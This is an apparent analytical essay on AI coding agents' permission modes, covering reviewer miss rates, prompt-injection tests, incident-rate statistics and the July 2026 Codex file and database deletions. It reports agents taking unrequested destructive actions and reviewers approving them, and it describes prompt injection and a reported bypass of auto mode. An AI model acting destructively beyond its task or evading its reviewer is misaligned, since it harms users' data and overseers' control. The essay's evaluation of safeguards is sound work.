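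Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. If users often approve requests without reading them, the 99.1% agreement is weak evidence of good judgement. The 90.3% denial rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic collected its own from real sessions.

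*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of out-of-scope actions on deliberately ambiguous requests. This test was much harder than Anthropic's because the requests left the limits unclear and the count included file edits that never reach the classifier.

Yang and colleagues later used the same tasks to find out why reviewers miss so much. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions they recorded, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. One such rule allowed the agent to delete only files belonging to its own user. A human reviewer with the same information could not have known about these rules either, so the misses partly reflect how the benchmark defines a correct answer. But real users also leave such rules unstated, and the loss is the same regardless of who should have stated them.

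Adding the missing rule to the request helped far more than using a stronger reviewer. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the other two products improved by a similar amount. All three also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Stronger reviewer models from the same developers did not reduce misses in Codex or in Alibaba's agent, Qwen Code. In Claude Code, the stronger model reduced misses from ten of 24 actions to one, but only because it refused to give any second-stage verdict and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

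When the agents reran the tasks with the limits spelled out, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Clear instructions prevented the dangerous attempts, so a reviewer had none to catch. But the instructions came from the benchmark's own answers, and an ordinary user would rarely write such a complete list.

### The Trajectory Labs comparison

A helpful agent can cause harm by mistake or because someone attacks it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message to make an agent follow them instead of its user's. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to measure how often these attacks succeed against Claude Code and Codex, using the latest public versions as of 17 July 2026.

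Trajectory Labs built 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times, making 720 attempts for each combination of model and mode. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking private data. The counts in the table are calculated from Anthropic's percentages.

| Agent and model | Reviewed mode | Permissive mode |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
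| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% (0 of 720 for each model) | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% (42 of 720) | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

In Codex, attacks succeeded about 70% less often under Auto-review than under Full Access. The reviewer may not account for the whole difference, because Full Access also removes the sandbox.

For Claude Code, the test gives very little information about auto mode's catch rate because the models provided most of the protection. An average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded across three models, or about two in 2,160, which left auto mode almost nothing to catch.

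Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives better evidence, because it includes models that attacks could often fool. In 129 browser scenarios run through Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and in 0.08% with auto mode. For Claude Mythos 5, the rate fell from 29.7% to zero. Part of this effect comes from software that works alongside the classifier, scanning incoming material for planted instructions and warning the agent. All Cowork users have that scanning anyway, so auto mode adds less protection for them than these figures suggest.

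Some features of the commissioned comparison could favour either company. The attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, which may have made the attacks more effective against its successors than against GPT-5.6 Sol. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. The figures also do not cover a new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published the results.

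### What zero successes can rule out

With zero successes in 720 attempts, the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%, so the risk may not be zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3 divided by *n*.

The attempts were probably not independent, because they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If all ten repeats of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 separate observations, and the upper bound would rise to about 4%.

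The system card shows that successful attacks can cluster heavily in a few scenarios. In the browser test without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 48 of 1,290. If those successes had been independent, they would have been spread across about 40 of the 129 scenarios, but they came from only 11. The correct bound for the Trajectory Labs result therefore lies between 0.4% and 4%, and may well be closer to 4%.

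Neither bound applies to attacks unlike those tested. In the same system card, Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security because real attackers can look for new ones. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relays security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time.

### The same kind of mode in different products

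Readers can infer little about an agent's risk from its use of a reviewed mode unless they also know the product. In the Trajectory Labs test, Claude models with no reviewer resisted attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did under Auto-review.

Yang and colleagues recorded both the agents' attempts and the reviewers' decisions on the same 128 ambiguous tasks. Claude Code's agent attempted 24 out-of-scope actions, and its reviewer approved 13 of them (54%). Codex's agent attempted 84, and its reviewer approved 78 (93%), so six times as many out-of-scope actions got through in Codex. The agents account for more of this gap than the reviewers do, because Codex's agent made 3.5 times as many attempts, while its reviewer's approval rate was 1.7 times as high.

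These ratios are rough. When Yang and colleagues reran Claude Code's reviewer on the same 24 actions, it missed 10 on the second run and 16 on the third. The two products also ran different models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5, and other versions would give different numbers. A pooled incident rate for "reviewed mode" would still combine two quite different risks, and it would change whenever users moved from one product to the other, even if neither product had become safer.

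## How mode choice distorts an incident rate

When a developer publishes a single incident rate for its agent, the figure is an average over the permission modes. Each mode counts in proportion to how much people use it:

R = Σ (share of use in mode *m* × incident rate in mode *m*)

R is the pooled rate, and Σ means summing over all the modes. The shares must be measured in the same unit of exposure as the rates. For example, Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review accounts for most of the Codex desktop app's token usage inside OpenAI (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). That share can be used to weight incidents per token but not incidents per session, because one long session can use as many tokens as dozens of short ones.

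### A safer model with a worse rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent causes 2 incidents per 100,000 sessions under manual approval and 20 in a permissive mode. If a quarter of sessions are permissive, the pooled rate per 100,000 is

R = (0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 20) = 6.5

If permissive use then grows to 40% of sessions, R rises by over 40%, to 9.2, although the model is the same and neither mode has become more dangerous.

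Suppose the developer also releases a model that causes 20% fewer incidents in every mode. The two rates fall to 1.6 and 16, but R is 7.4, still higher than at the start. Anyone who follows only the pooled rate would conclude that the new model is more dangerous. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

A standardised rate avoids the reversal by holding each mode's share of use fixed. With the old shares, the new model's rate is (0.75 × 1.6) + (0.25 × 16) = 5.2, which is 20% below the old model's 6.5 and matches the model's improvement.

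| Invented example | Approval rate | Permissive rate | Permissive share | Pooled rate | Standardised to a 25% share |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| At the start | 2 | 20 | 25% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| More permissive use | 2 | 20 | 40% | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| More permissive use and a safer model | 1.6 | 16 | 40% | 7.4 | 5.2 |

The pooled rate is still useful for measuring how much harm a product causes, because users in the last row do suffer 7.4 incidents per 100,000 sessions. A developer should use the standardised rate to judge whether the model has improved.

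The distortion can also make a developer's model seem to have become safer. If permissive use fell from 25% to 10% of sessions, perhaps because a reviewed mode became the default and was no less safe than manual approval, R would fall from 6.5 to 3.8 with no change in the model.

The choice of fixed shares matters when modes improve by different amounts. If a clearer prompt halves the incident rate under manual approval but does not change the permissive rate, the standardised rate falls by 12% with a 25% permissive share and by 7% with a 40% share. If a developer publishes the rate and share for each mode, readers can repeat this calculation with any shares they choose.

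Even if the mix of permission modes stays the same, the incident rate can change because the work changes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Operating software, which includes deploying it and monitoring live systems, rose from 14% to 21%. If operating software caused 10 incidents per 100,000 sessions and all other work caused 2 (again, invented numbers), this increase alone would raise the pooled rate by 18%.

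Changes in who uses an agent, and for what, can also shift a statistic without any change in the model. The longest turns in Claude Code grew until January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggested two possible reasons. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have made sessions more varied, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

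### Would other people suffer the permissive users' rate?

In the invented example, permissive sessions have ten times the incident rate of sessions with manual approval. The permissive rate, 20 incidents per 100,000 sessions, comes from people who chose that mode. If people who now approve each action stopped doing so, their rate could be far higher or far lower.

First suppose that 60% of permissive sessions run on disposable machines, where incidents do no harm worth counting. All the harm then comes from the remaining 40%, so the rate on ordinary machines is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. If only 10% of the other users' sessions would run on disposable machines, their rate without approval would be 0.9 × 50 = 45. The observed rate of 20 therefore understates their risk by more than half.

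Suppose instead that the machines are alike but permissive sessions contain five times as many consequential actions, such as deleting data or changing a live service. If each such action is equally risky for everyone, the other users' rate without approval would be 20 ÷ 5 = 4, so the observed rate of 20 would overstate their risk fivefold.

Both differences could exist at once, in which case the other users' rate would be 45 ÷ 5 = 9. This is closer to 20 only because two large errors partly cancel.

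These corrections change how much harm manual approval appears to prevent. The other users' rate with approval is 2. Approval therefore prevents about 96% of the harm if their rate in permissive mode would be 45, but only half if it would be 4. The uncorrected comparison gives 90%.

They also change how much the pooled rate shifts when people move between modes. In the earlier example, permissive use grew from 25% to 40% of sessions, and the pooled rate of 9.2 assumed that the newcomers took on the permissive users' rate of 20. The pooled rate would instead be 13 if the newcomers' own rate were 45, or 6.8 if it were 4.

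Standardising by mode does not solve this problem, because the newcomers change the average rate of the mode they join. If the newcomers' incident rate is 4, the permissive rate falls from 20 to 14 and the standardised rate falls from 6.5 to 5. The model appears 23% safer, although it has not changed and the newcomers now have twice as many incidents as before. If the newcomers' rate is 45, the same model appears 36% more dangerous. To avoid this, a developer would have to hold the type of machine and the kind of work fixed, as well as the mode.

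The direction of the bias depends on whether a difference raises or lowers harm among permissive users:

| If permissive users, compared with others, ... | their incident rate, as a forecast for others, is ... |
| :--- | :--- |
| work more often on disposable machines | too low |
| keep better backups | too low, if only lasting losses count |
| notice less of the harm their agents do | too low |
| give the agent more consequential actions per session | too high per session |
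| have more access to live systems | too high |
| know more about the task | probably too low per action, uncertain per session |

Users' knowledge of the task can raise or lower the incident rate. In its study of expertise, Anthropic had a model rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. The agent typically took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about twelve per prompt from an expert, so experts may give it more opportunities to do harm in a session. But 28% to 33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher ended in success that could be verified from the transcript, compared with 15% of novices' sessions. Experts were also more likely to rescue a session that ran into trouble. These are measures of success rather than harm, but people who direct an agent well probably also prevent some accidents.

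### The assumptions behind carrying a rate across

Epidemiologists have a similar problem, which they call transportability, when they want to know whether a drug that worked in one country will work in another. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, with four assumptions that every such analysis needs and that are hard to meet for agents.

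A comparison between modes is valid for the people studied only if no unmeasured confounder explains the difference. Random assignment addresses confounding by design. Without it, the groups have to be exchangeable, meaning they would have had the same outcomes if both had used the same mode. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* warns that observational studies generally violate this condition, though researchers may come closer to meeting it by comparing people who are alike on other measured characteristics.

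The second assumption is that researchers have measured and adjusted for every characteristic that changes a mode's effect and differs between the people studied and the people the result is applied to. To apply a whole incident rate rather than a mode's effect, they must also adjust for any difference between the groups that changes the amount of harm, even if it has no bearing on how well approval works.

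With permission modes, these two assumptions are largely the same. Permissive users are the study population, everyone else is the target population, and the choice of mode itself separates them. Applying the permissive users' incident rate to everyone else requires assuming that, for the same type of machine, work and skill, both groups would have the same incident rate without approval. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* notes that researchers can verify some of the assumptions behind such transfers but not others. The assumption of equal risk is hard to verify because it concerns what would happen to people in a mode they did not choose.

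The estimate also requires overlap, meaning that permissive users must include at least some people like those in the target group. Otherwise there are no sessions from which to estimate the target group's risk. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% of respondents refused blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. If hardly anyone lets an unchecked agent access patient records, the permissive users' rate contains almost no information about the risk there. Trębacz and colleagues had a related problem at OpenAI, where ordinary internal use included too few of the rare, possibly dangerous cases, so they tested Auto-review on synthetic ones.

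Finally, one group's use must not affect the other's outcomes, and both groups must measure outcomes the same way. The first condition fails if two developers share a code repository and one developer's agent overwrites the other's work. The second fails if people who approve each command notice a wrong deletion at once, while people who leave an agent running overnight discover it weeks later or never.

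The treatment also must not come in several versions with different effects, a condition that *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* calls consistency. "Permissive mode" fails this condition if some users run it inside a container and others on a laptop with company passwords.

When the assumptions are reasonable, the correction can be simple. Adamson and colleagues point out that researchers usually need only the outcomes from the original group and the distribution of relevant characteristics in the target group. In the first invented example, a developer would need to know that 60% of permissive sessions and 10% of other sessions use disposable machines. Ordinary machines account for 40% of permissive sessions but 90% of the others, so the developer would count each incident on an ordinary machine 2.25 times (0.9 ÷ 0.4), which turns 20 into 45. The developer can make this estimate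 even if no one in the target group has run an agent without approval.

Adamson and colleagues advise against a formal transfer when the assumptions are not reasonable. Researchers can instead describe how the groups differ or collect new data in the target group.

Random assignment supports a result within a trial, but other populations may differ from the trial's in ways that change the effect. *Transporting the effect of the ASSIST school-based smoking prevention intervention* uses a trial that randomly assigned either an anti-smoking programme or usual practice, and estimates how the programme would have affected weekly smoking in later populations, up to 2021. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers has the same limitation as that trial.

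### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in August 2026, it also published data from real use as evidence that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review in May and June, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

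A model gave each flagged session two scores from 0 to 10, one for severity and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. The published percentages count harm of severity 7 or above, and Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

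The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they are not incident rates per session. Invented totals show why this matters. Suppose each mode has a million sessions, and 50 in each contain serious unrequested harm:

| Invented totals | Manual approval | Auto mode |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 794 | 2,083 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 50 | 50 |
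| Harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harm per 100,000 sessions | 5 | 5 |

The two modes are equally dangerous. The only difference is that the pipeline flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, which is enough to reproduce Anthropic's percentages exactly.

For harm that the pipeline flags, the rate per session is the share of sessions flagged multiplied by the share of those that contain harm. The second share is about 2.6 times as high for manual approval as for auto mode (6.3 against 2.4), so auto mode has the lower rate unless the pipeline flags its sessions at least 2.6 times as often. Manual approval has 2.6 times the harm per session if the pipeline flags both equally often, and about 30% more if it flags auto mode sessions twice as often. If it flags them five times as often, auto mode has almost twice the harm per session.

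Anthropic does not report how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode or what triggers a flag. Auto mode sessions might attract more flags because they run longer and contain more commands, or because the classifier blocks some of those commands. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, the classifier had blocked at least one command in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. If blocks triggered flags, the flagged auto mode sessions would include many in which the classifier had already prevented the harm. This would lower auto mode's percentage without showing how much harm got through across all sessions. But people using manual approval might complain more in the conversation, which could also attract flags. The pipeline may also miss some harm, and it may miss more in one mode than in the other.

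Without the totals, readers can't even judge whether chance could explain the gap. Five harmful sessions out of 79 and two out of 83 would also give 6.3% and 2.4%, and a difference of three sessions could easily be luck. If each group had fifty harmful sessions, as in the table, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

#### Who was in each group

The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, people on Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether to allow training on their data, while Anthropic does not train on data from Team, Enterprise and API customers unless they opt in. The comparison therefore probably includes few of the companies whose engineers routinely work on production systems. People with confidential code may also be less likely to agree, even on a personal plan.

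The two groups may also have used different models. In mid-April 2026, auto mode became available to Max subscribers on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic (2026) called its strongest coding model yet. Auto mode reached the cheaper Pro plan and Sonnet 4.6 only in the week of 18 May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). For the first part of the comparison, Pro subscribers could therefore appear only in the manual group. If Opus 4.7 attempted fewer dangerous actions than Sonnet 4.6, or if Max subscribers were more skilled, the auto mode group would have had less harm even if the classifier were useless.

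Adjusting for such differences can greatly change a result. In Anthropic's study of expertise, experts' prompts led to about 2.4 times as many actions as novices' prompts. After the researchers accounted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale added only about 9% more actions, or about 1.4 times as many over four steps. Most of the original gap therefore came from other differences between the sessions. Anthropic reports no such adjustment for the flagged sessions.

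It is also unclear how Anthropic classified sessions that used more than one mode. Auto mode returns control to the user after repeated blocks, so sessions in which an agent keeps attempting dangerous actions are the most likely to end under manual approval. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If Anthropic counted such sessions as manually approved, some of auto mode's hardest cases would have moved to the manual group. Counting them as auto mode would have the opposite effect.

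The published comparison has no group for `bypassPermissions`, so it cannot show how much harm users of that mode suffer or whether auto mode is safer for them. Yet moving people out of that mode could be one of the main benefits of the new default.

#### How a model judged the harm

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives some reason for caution about the grader, although it concerns a different tool, Anthropic Insights, in which Claude answers researchers' questions about large samples of conversations and groups the answers. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to name a problem when asked to characterise harms, even if the problem is minor. It also warns that the tool's open-ended groupings cannot support strong claims about how common a harm is, but this does not directly apply to the flagged-session comparison, which used numerical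 scales.

Grading errors could create the gap only if the grader treated the two modes differently. If it exaggerated harm equally in both, wrongly adding one percentage point to each figure, the true shares would be 5.3% and 1.4%, and the relative gap would be larger than the published one.

The scale for explicit requests could produce such a difference. Under manual approval, a user consents to a risky command by clicking a button, while in auto mode the user may have to write out exactly what the agent should do before the classifier allows it. If two users wanted the same disastrous deletion, the grader might record it as an explicit request in auto mode and as unrequested harm under manual approval, which would make auto mode look safer. If the grader counted a click as a request, it would leave out many of the mistakes that careless approval lets through, and manual approval would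 look safer than it is. Anthropic does not explain how the grader handled approvals.

#### What would settle it, and what the result supports

The most useful missing numbers are the total sessions and flagged sessions in each mode. Anyone could use them to convert the percentages into rates of flagged harm per session. Anthropic would also need to grade a random sample of unflagged sessions to estimate what the pipeline misses. It would need to compare the modes within the same plan, model and month, and assign each harmful action to the mode in use when the action ran.

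Outside researchers could help with some of this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed roughly 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May without seeing them. The sample did not depend on safety flags, but serious harm may be too rare for a sample this size. At the invented pooled rate of 6.5 per 100,000, it would contain about 16 incidents, only about four of them under manual approval.

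Even without these numbers, the flagged sessions show that manual approval does not reliably stop serious harm. If the grader was even roughly right, people in ordinary use let through damage to production systems that they had not explicitly requested. The result also makes it less likely that auto mode is much more dangerous than manual approval as people actually practise it. To hide a large difference, the pipeline would have to flag auto mode sessions far more often or miss much more of their harm. The result agrees with the experiment on paid testers, but it does not justify saying that auto mode more than halves serious harm.

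### Do auto mode users really produce more?

Anthropic reports about 25% more pull requests from auto mode users. This figure has the same problem as an incident rate, because people who produce more may be more likely to choose auto mode.

Suppose busy developers submit 12 pull requests a month and others submit 4, whatever mode they use. If half of manual approval users are busy, that group averages 8 per person. If three quarters of auto mode users are busy, that group averages 10. Auto mode users then submit 25% more on average, although the mode has no effect on anyone's output.

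Anthropic does not say whether it compared auto mode users with colleagues, with developers at other companies, or with their own earlier work. Comparing the same people before and after they switched would remove stable differences between users in how busy they are. The result would still reflect anything else that changed at the same time, such as a better model or a deadline that prompted the switch.

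Auto mode users may also use the agent more. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, which found that developers who adopted Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI had a sustained increase in merged pull requests. Some of the 25% could therefore come from using a coding agent at all, rather than from the permission mode.

A reviewed mode could still plausibly raise output. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often under Auto-review than under manual approval, and an agent that doesn't have to wait can finish more work. Anthropic's figure is compatible with a real gain of 25%, a smaller one or none. To find out which, a company could offer auto mode to randomly chosen teams first and compare their output with that of teams that don't have it yet. It would also have to check the quality of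 the work, since developers can submit more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

If the gain is real, it affects the safety comparison too. Suppose auto mode users submit 25% more pull requests per week than developers under manual approval and cause 20% less harm per pull request. Both groups then cause the same harm per week (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), so auto mode makes a given amount of work safer without reducing weekly harm.

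## What incident reports from permissive users show

Much of the public evidence about harm in permissive modes comes from users who lost something and posted about it, because Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions left out `bypassPermissions`. In the best-known cases, from July 2026, several people reported that Codex had deleted their files or databases. OpenAI linked such deletions mainly to Full Access. These reports help explain how an agent can destroy the wrong thing, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens in each mode.

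### The July 2026 deletions

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, reported on 10 July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. OpenAI had released Sol, the flagship of its GPT-5.6 models, the day before. According to *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, the model was doing a cleanup task when a sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job, mishandled the variable `$HOME`. This variable holds the location of the user's home directory, and the sub-agent then ran `rm -rf` on that directory. Shumer stopped the process, but not before it had done serious damage.

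On 13 July the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported the loss of a production database. He had asked an AI agent for seed data, which is sample records for local testing. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, the agent ran the project's test suite and then a cleanup command, `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`, which empties the users table and any tables that depend on it. The project's address for the test database pointed to the live one. A person running the same cleanup would probably have emptied the same table.

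The developer Joey Kudish had a less serious loss. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* that the agent finished Kudish's task correctly, then began a cleanup he had not requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish recovered them from backups.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions by GPT-5.6 (reproduced in Willison, 2026, 16 July). He said the deletions most commonly occurred in Full Access, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review in use. The model tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory and then deleted `$HOME` itself by mistake.

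The statement does not explain the mistake further, but normal shell behavior could cause it. To run a test without touching the user's settings, an agent can point `$HOME` at a temporary folder, run the test and delete the folder. The new value may apply to only one command, in which case a separate command to delete `$HOME` would target the user's real home directory.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes more of Sottiaux's response. He wrote that OpenAI did not want the system to behave this way even in Full Access, and that such incidents happened "extremely rarely". OpenAI planned to change its standing instructions to the model, guide more users towards safer permission modes, and add safeguards to the software around the model. He also promised a detailed post-mortem in the coming days.

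Codex version 0.144.5 was released on 16 July. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that this version recognised more forms of forced deletion and gave clearer reasons for rejecting a command. Vaughan says the check for forced deletion works under every approval policy and already covered `rm -rf` before the update. This is hard to reconcile with Shumer's screenshot, which showed the agent running an `rm -rf` command. Either the check did not recognise his command or it did not apply in his setup.

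### What OpenAI changed in August

Two short news summaries describe the fixes that followed, but neither reproduces a post-mortem by OpenAI. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists instructions not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, stronger automated checks on high-risk deletions, and extra safety training for the model. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) adds that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it, and that OpenAI closed a path through which users could turn on Full Access by accident.

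The fix for unintended activation matters for the statistics because people who enter Full Access by accident have no particular reason to set up a container or make a fresh backup beforehand. They may therefore lose more than people who choose the mode. Renascence treats accidental activation as a key condition of the deletions but does not give the number of users affected. Sottiaux's July statement does not mention accidental activation.

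A check on file paths would probably not have saved Lemos's database, because the agent emptied it with a database command sent to an address that the project supplied.

OpenAI's changes also make later figures harder to interpret. Training the model to act more safely and steering users away from Full Access could each reduce the number of deletions, so a drop would not show how much the model itself had improved.

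*Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a further deletion, on 4 August, that had a different cause. A Codex user on Windows asked the agent to audit files from earlier sessions, and the agent deleted the user's home directory. Vaughan traces the destructive command to the text of Codex's own safety instructions, which was in a session log and which Bash mistakenly executed as code. A count of home directories deleted by Codex would group this case with Shumer's, but training the model to handle `$HOME` correctly would not have prevented this one.

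### Whose permission mode is known

Of the three users who reported incidents in July, only Shumer is clearly on record as using Full Access. Ticong notes that Shumer acknowledged using it, but doesn't say which mode Lemos or Kudish used. The news report *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Accidentally Deletes User Files* says OpenAI confirmed that the model can delete databases as well as files in Full Access, but the statement that Willison reproduces mentions only files.

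Lemos's loss could have happened even without Full Access. Codex's default sandbox normally keeps commands from reaching a remote database, but a user can allow network access in the settings or approve a request to run the tests outside the sandbox. Such a request would look routine and might not show that the test address pointed to live data.

Several accounts described a stronger link with Full Access than Sottiaux had. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says "almost always" where he said "most commonly". The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* simply says the problem appears under Full Access without a sandbox. Vaughan claims in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported incident involved Full Access with no sandbox.

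The same article describes an earlier deletion under Auto-review. In April 2026, a user's agent was rewriting a program in another language and decided the new version was complete enough to begin cleaning up. Auto-review approved the agent's `rm -rf` command, and the user lost the entire project. Vaughan attributes this to Sol, which OpenAI did not release until July, so he has at least the model or the date wrong. If the rest is accurate, the reviewer received the dangerous command and approved it.

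Full Access also appeared in reports from March 2026, before GPT-5.6 existed. The forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* began with a post from a user who lost about 370 GB while running GPT-5.4 in Full Access. Another user lost about 700 GB after asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project. Of the twelve people who describe their own losses in the earlier part of the thread, six state or imply that they had given Codex full access, one was using default permissions, and five do not give a mode.

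Full Access accounts for between 50% and 92% of those twelve losses, depending on which modes were in use in the five unknown cases. Excluding those cases gives 86%, but that estimate is reliable only if people who omitted their mode resembled those who mentioned it. Someone who has just learned that Full Access is dangerous may be more likely to name it as the cause.

A later post in the same thread mentions the mode for the opposite reason. On 22 September, a friend of the poster lost the contents of a Mac's Documents folder on the day they first used the Codex desktop app. The poster stressed that the friend had not used Full Access. The session log showed a sandbox limited to one folder and no command that deleted the Documents folder. The approval setting required Codex to ask. The Trash had changed five seconds before the app created its own folder, and before the agent ran any command,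 so the poster suspected the app's setup process. An incident count might record this under manual approval, although the agent may have done nothing wrong.

| Reported loss | Permission mode | Apparent cause |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| April 2026, project folder | Auto-review | Premature cleanup, which the reviewer approved |
| July 2026, Shumer's home directory | Full Access | Mishandled `$HOME` |
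| July 2026, Lemos's database | Not clearly established | Test address pointed to live data |
| July 2026, Kudish's files | Not given | Wrong or incomplete path |
| September 2026, Documents folder on a Mac | Ask for approval | Unknown, possibly the app's setup |

### The share of deletions is not the chance of a deletion

Suppose OpenAI found that 95% of all deletions occurred in Full Access. A user deciding whether to turn the mode on needs to know the chance that a session in Full Access ends in a deletion. Calculating that chance from the 95% figure also requires knowing how much people use each mode.

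Suppose a million sessions include 100 deletions, 95 of them in Full Access. If 30% of sessions use Full Access, its rate is 95 deletions in 300,000 sessions, or about 32 per 100,000. The other modes have five in 700,000, or about 0.7 per 100,000. The Full Access rate is therefore about 44 times as high.

If 80% of sessions use Full Access, the same 95 deletions are spread over 800,000 sessions, or about 12 per 100,000. The other modes have five in 200,000, or 2.5 per 100,000. Full Access now has only about five times the rate, although it still accounts for 95% of deletions. In general:

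relative rate = [*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*u* ÷ (1 − *u*)]

Here *s* is the share of deletions in Full Access and *u* is the share of use. The table gives the Full Access rate as a multiple of the rate in all other modes:

| Share of deletions in Full Access | If 30% of use is in Full Access | If 80% of use is in Full Access |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 60% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 9.3 | 1 |
| 95% | 44 | 4.8 |
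| 99% | 231 | 25 |

If Full Access accounted for 60% of deletions and 80% of use, its deletion rate would be lower than that of the other modes. The phrase "most commonly" is consistent with every row of the table.

Sottiaux did not give Full Access's share of deletions or its share of use, or say how many reports made up the "handful". If there were five reports and four involved Full Access, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying share would run from about 28% to over 99%, even if the five were a random sample of all deletions. The reports were not a random sample, because OpenAI could investigate only the cases it learned of.

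The twelve losses in the March thread give a similarly wide range. If 30% of use was in Full Access, its loss rate would be between 2.3 and 26 times that of other modes, depending on which modes the unknown cases involved. If 80% was, it would be between 0.25 and 2.75 times, so Full Access could have either a lower or a higher rate than other modes. These calculations also assume that people in different modes are equally likely to report a loss.

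The absolute risk can't be calculated from the relative rate. If the 100 deletions had occurred in 100 million sessions instead of one million, each rate would be a hundred times lower, but their ratio would be the same. Sottiaux's "extremely rarely" is a claim about absolute risk, but the statement includes no total of sessions, users or commands to check it against.

Even an exact relative rate would not measure what Full Access does to a given user's risk, because people choose the mode.

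### When the model changes and the mode does not

Full Access had no sandbox or approvals before or after GPT-5.6 came out. If the deletion rate within that mode rose after the release, the mode's unchanged rules could not explain the rise.

Suppose Full Access users had 10 harmful deletions per million sessions with an older model and 30 with its successor. Nobody checks the commands, so the catch rate is close to zero with both models. If the users, tasks and machines stayed the same, the new model must be attempting about three times as many harmful deletions. Those attempts would still succeed because of the mode, and a sandbox might have stopped most of them with either model.

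There is some evidence that the model contributed in July. In OpenAI's pre-release tests, Sol took severe unrequested actions more often than GPT-5.5, according to Vaughan. The August fixes also reportedly included more training, which suggests that OpenAI did not believe the permission mode was the only problem.

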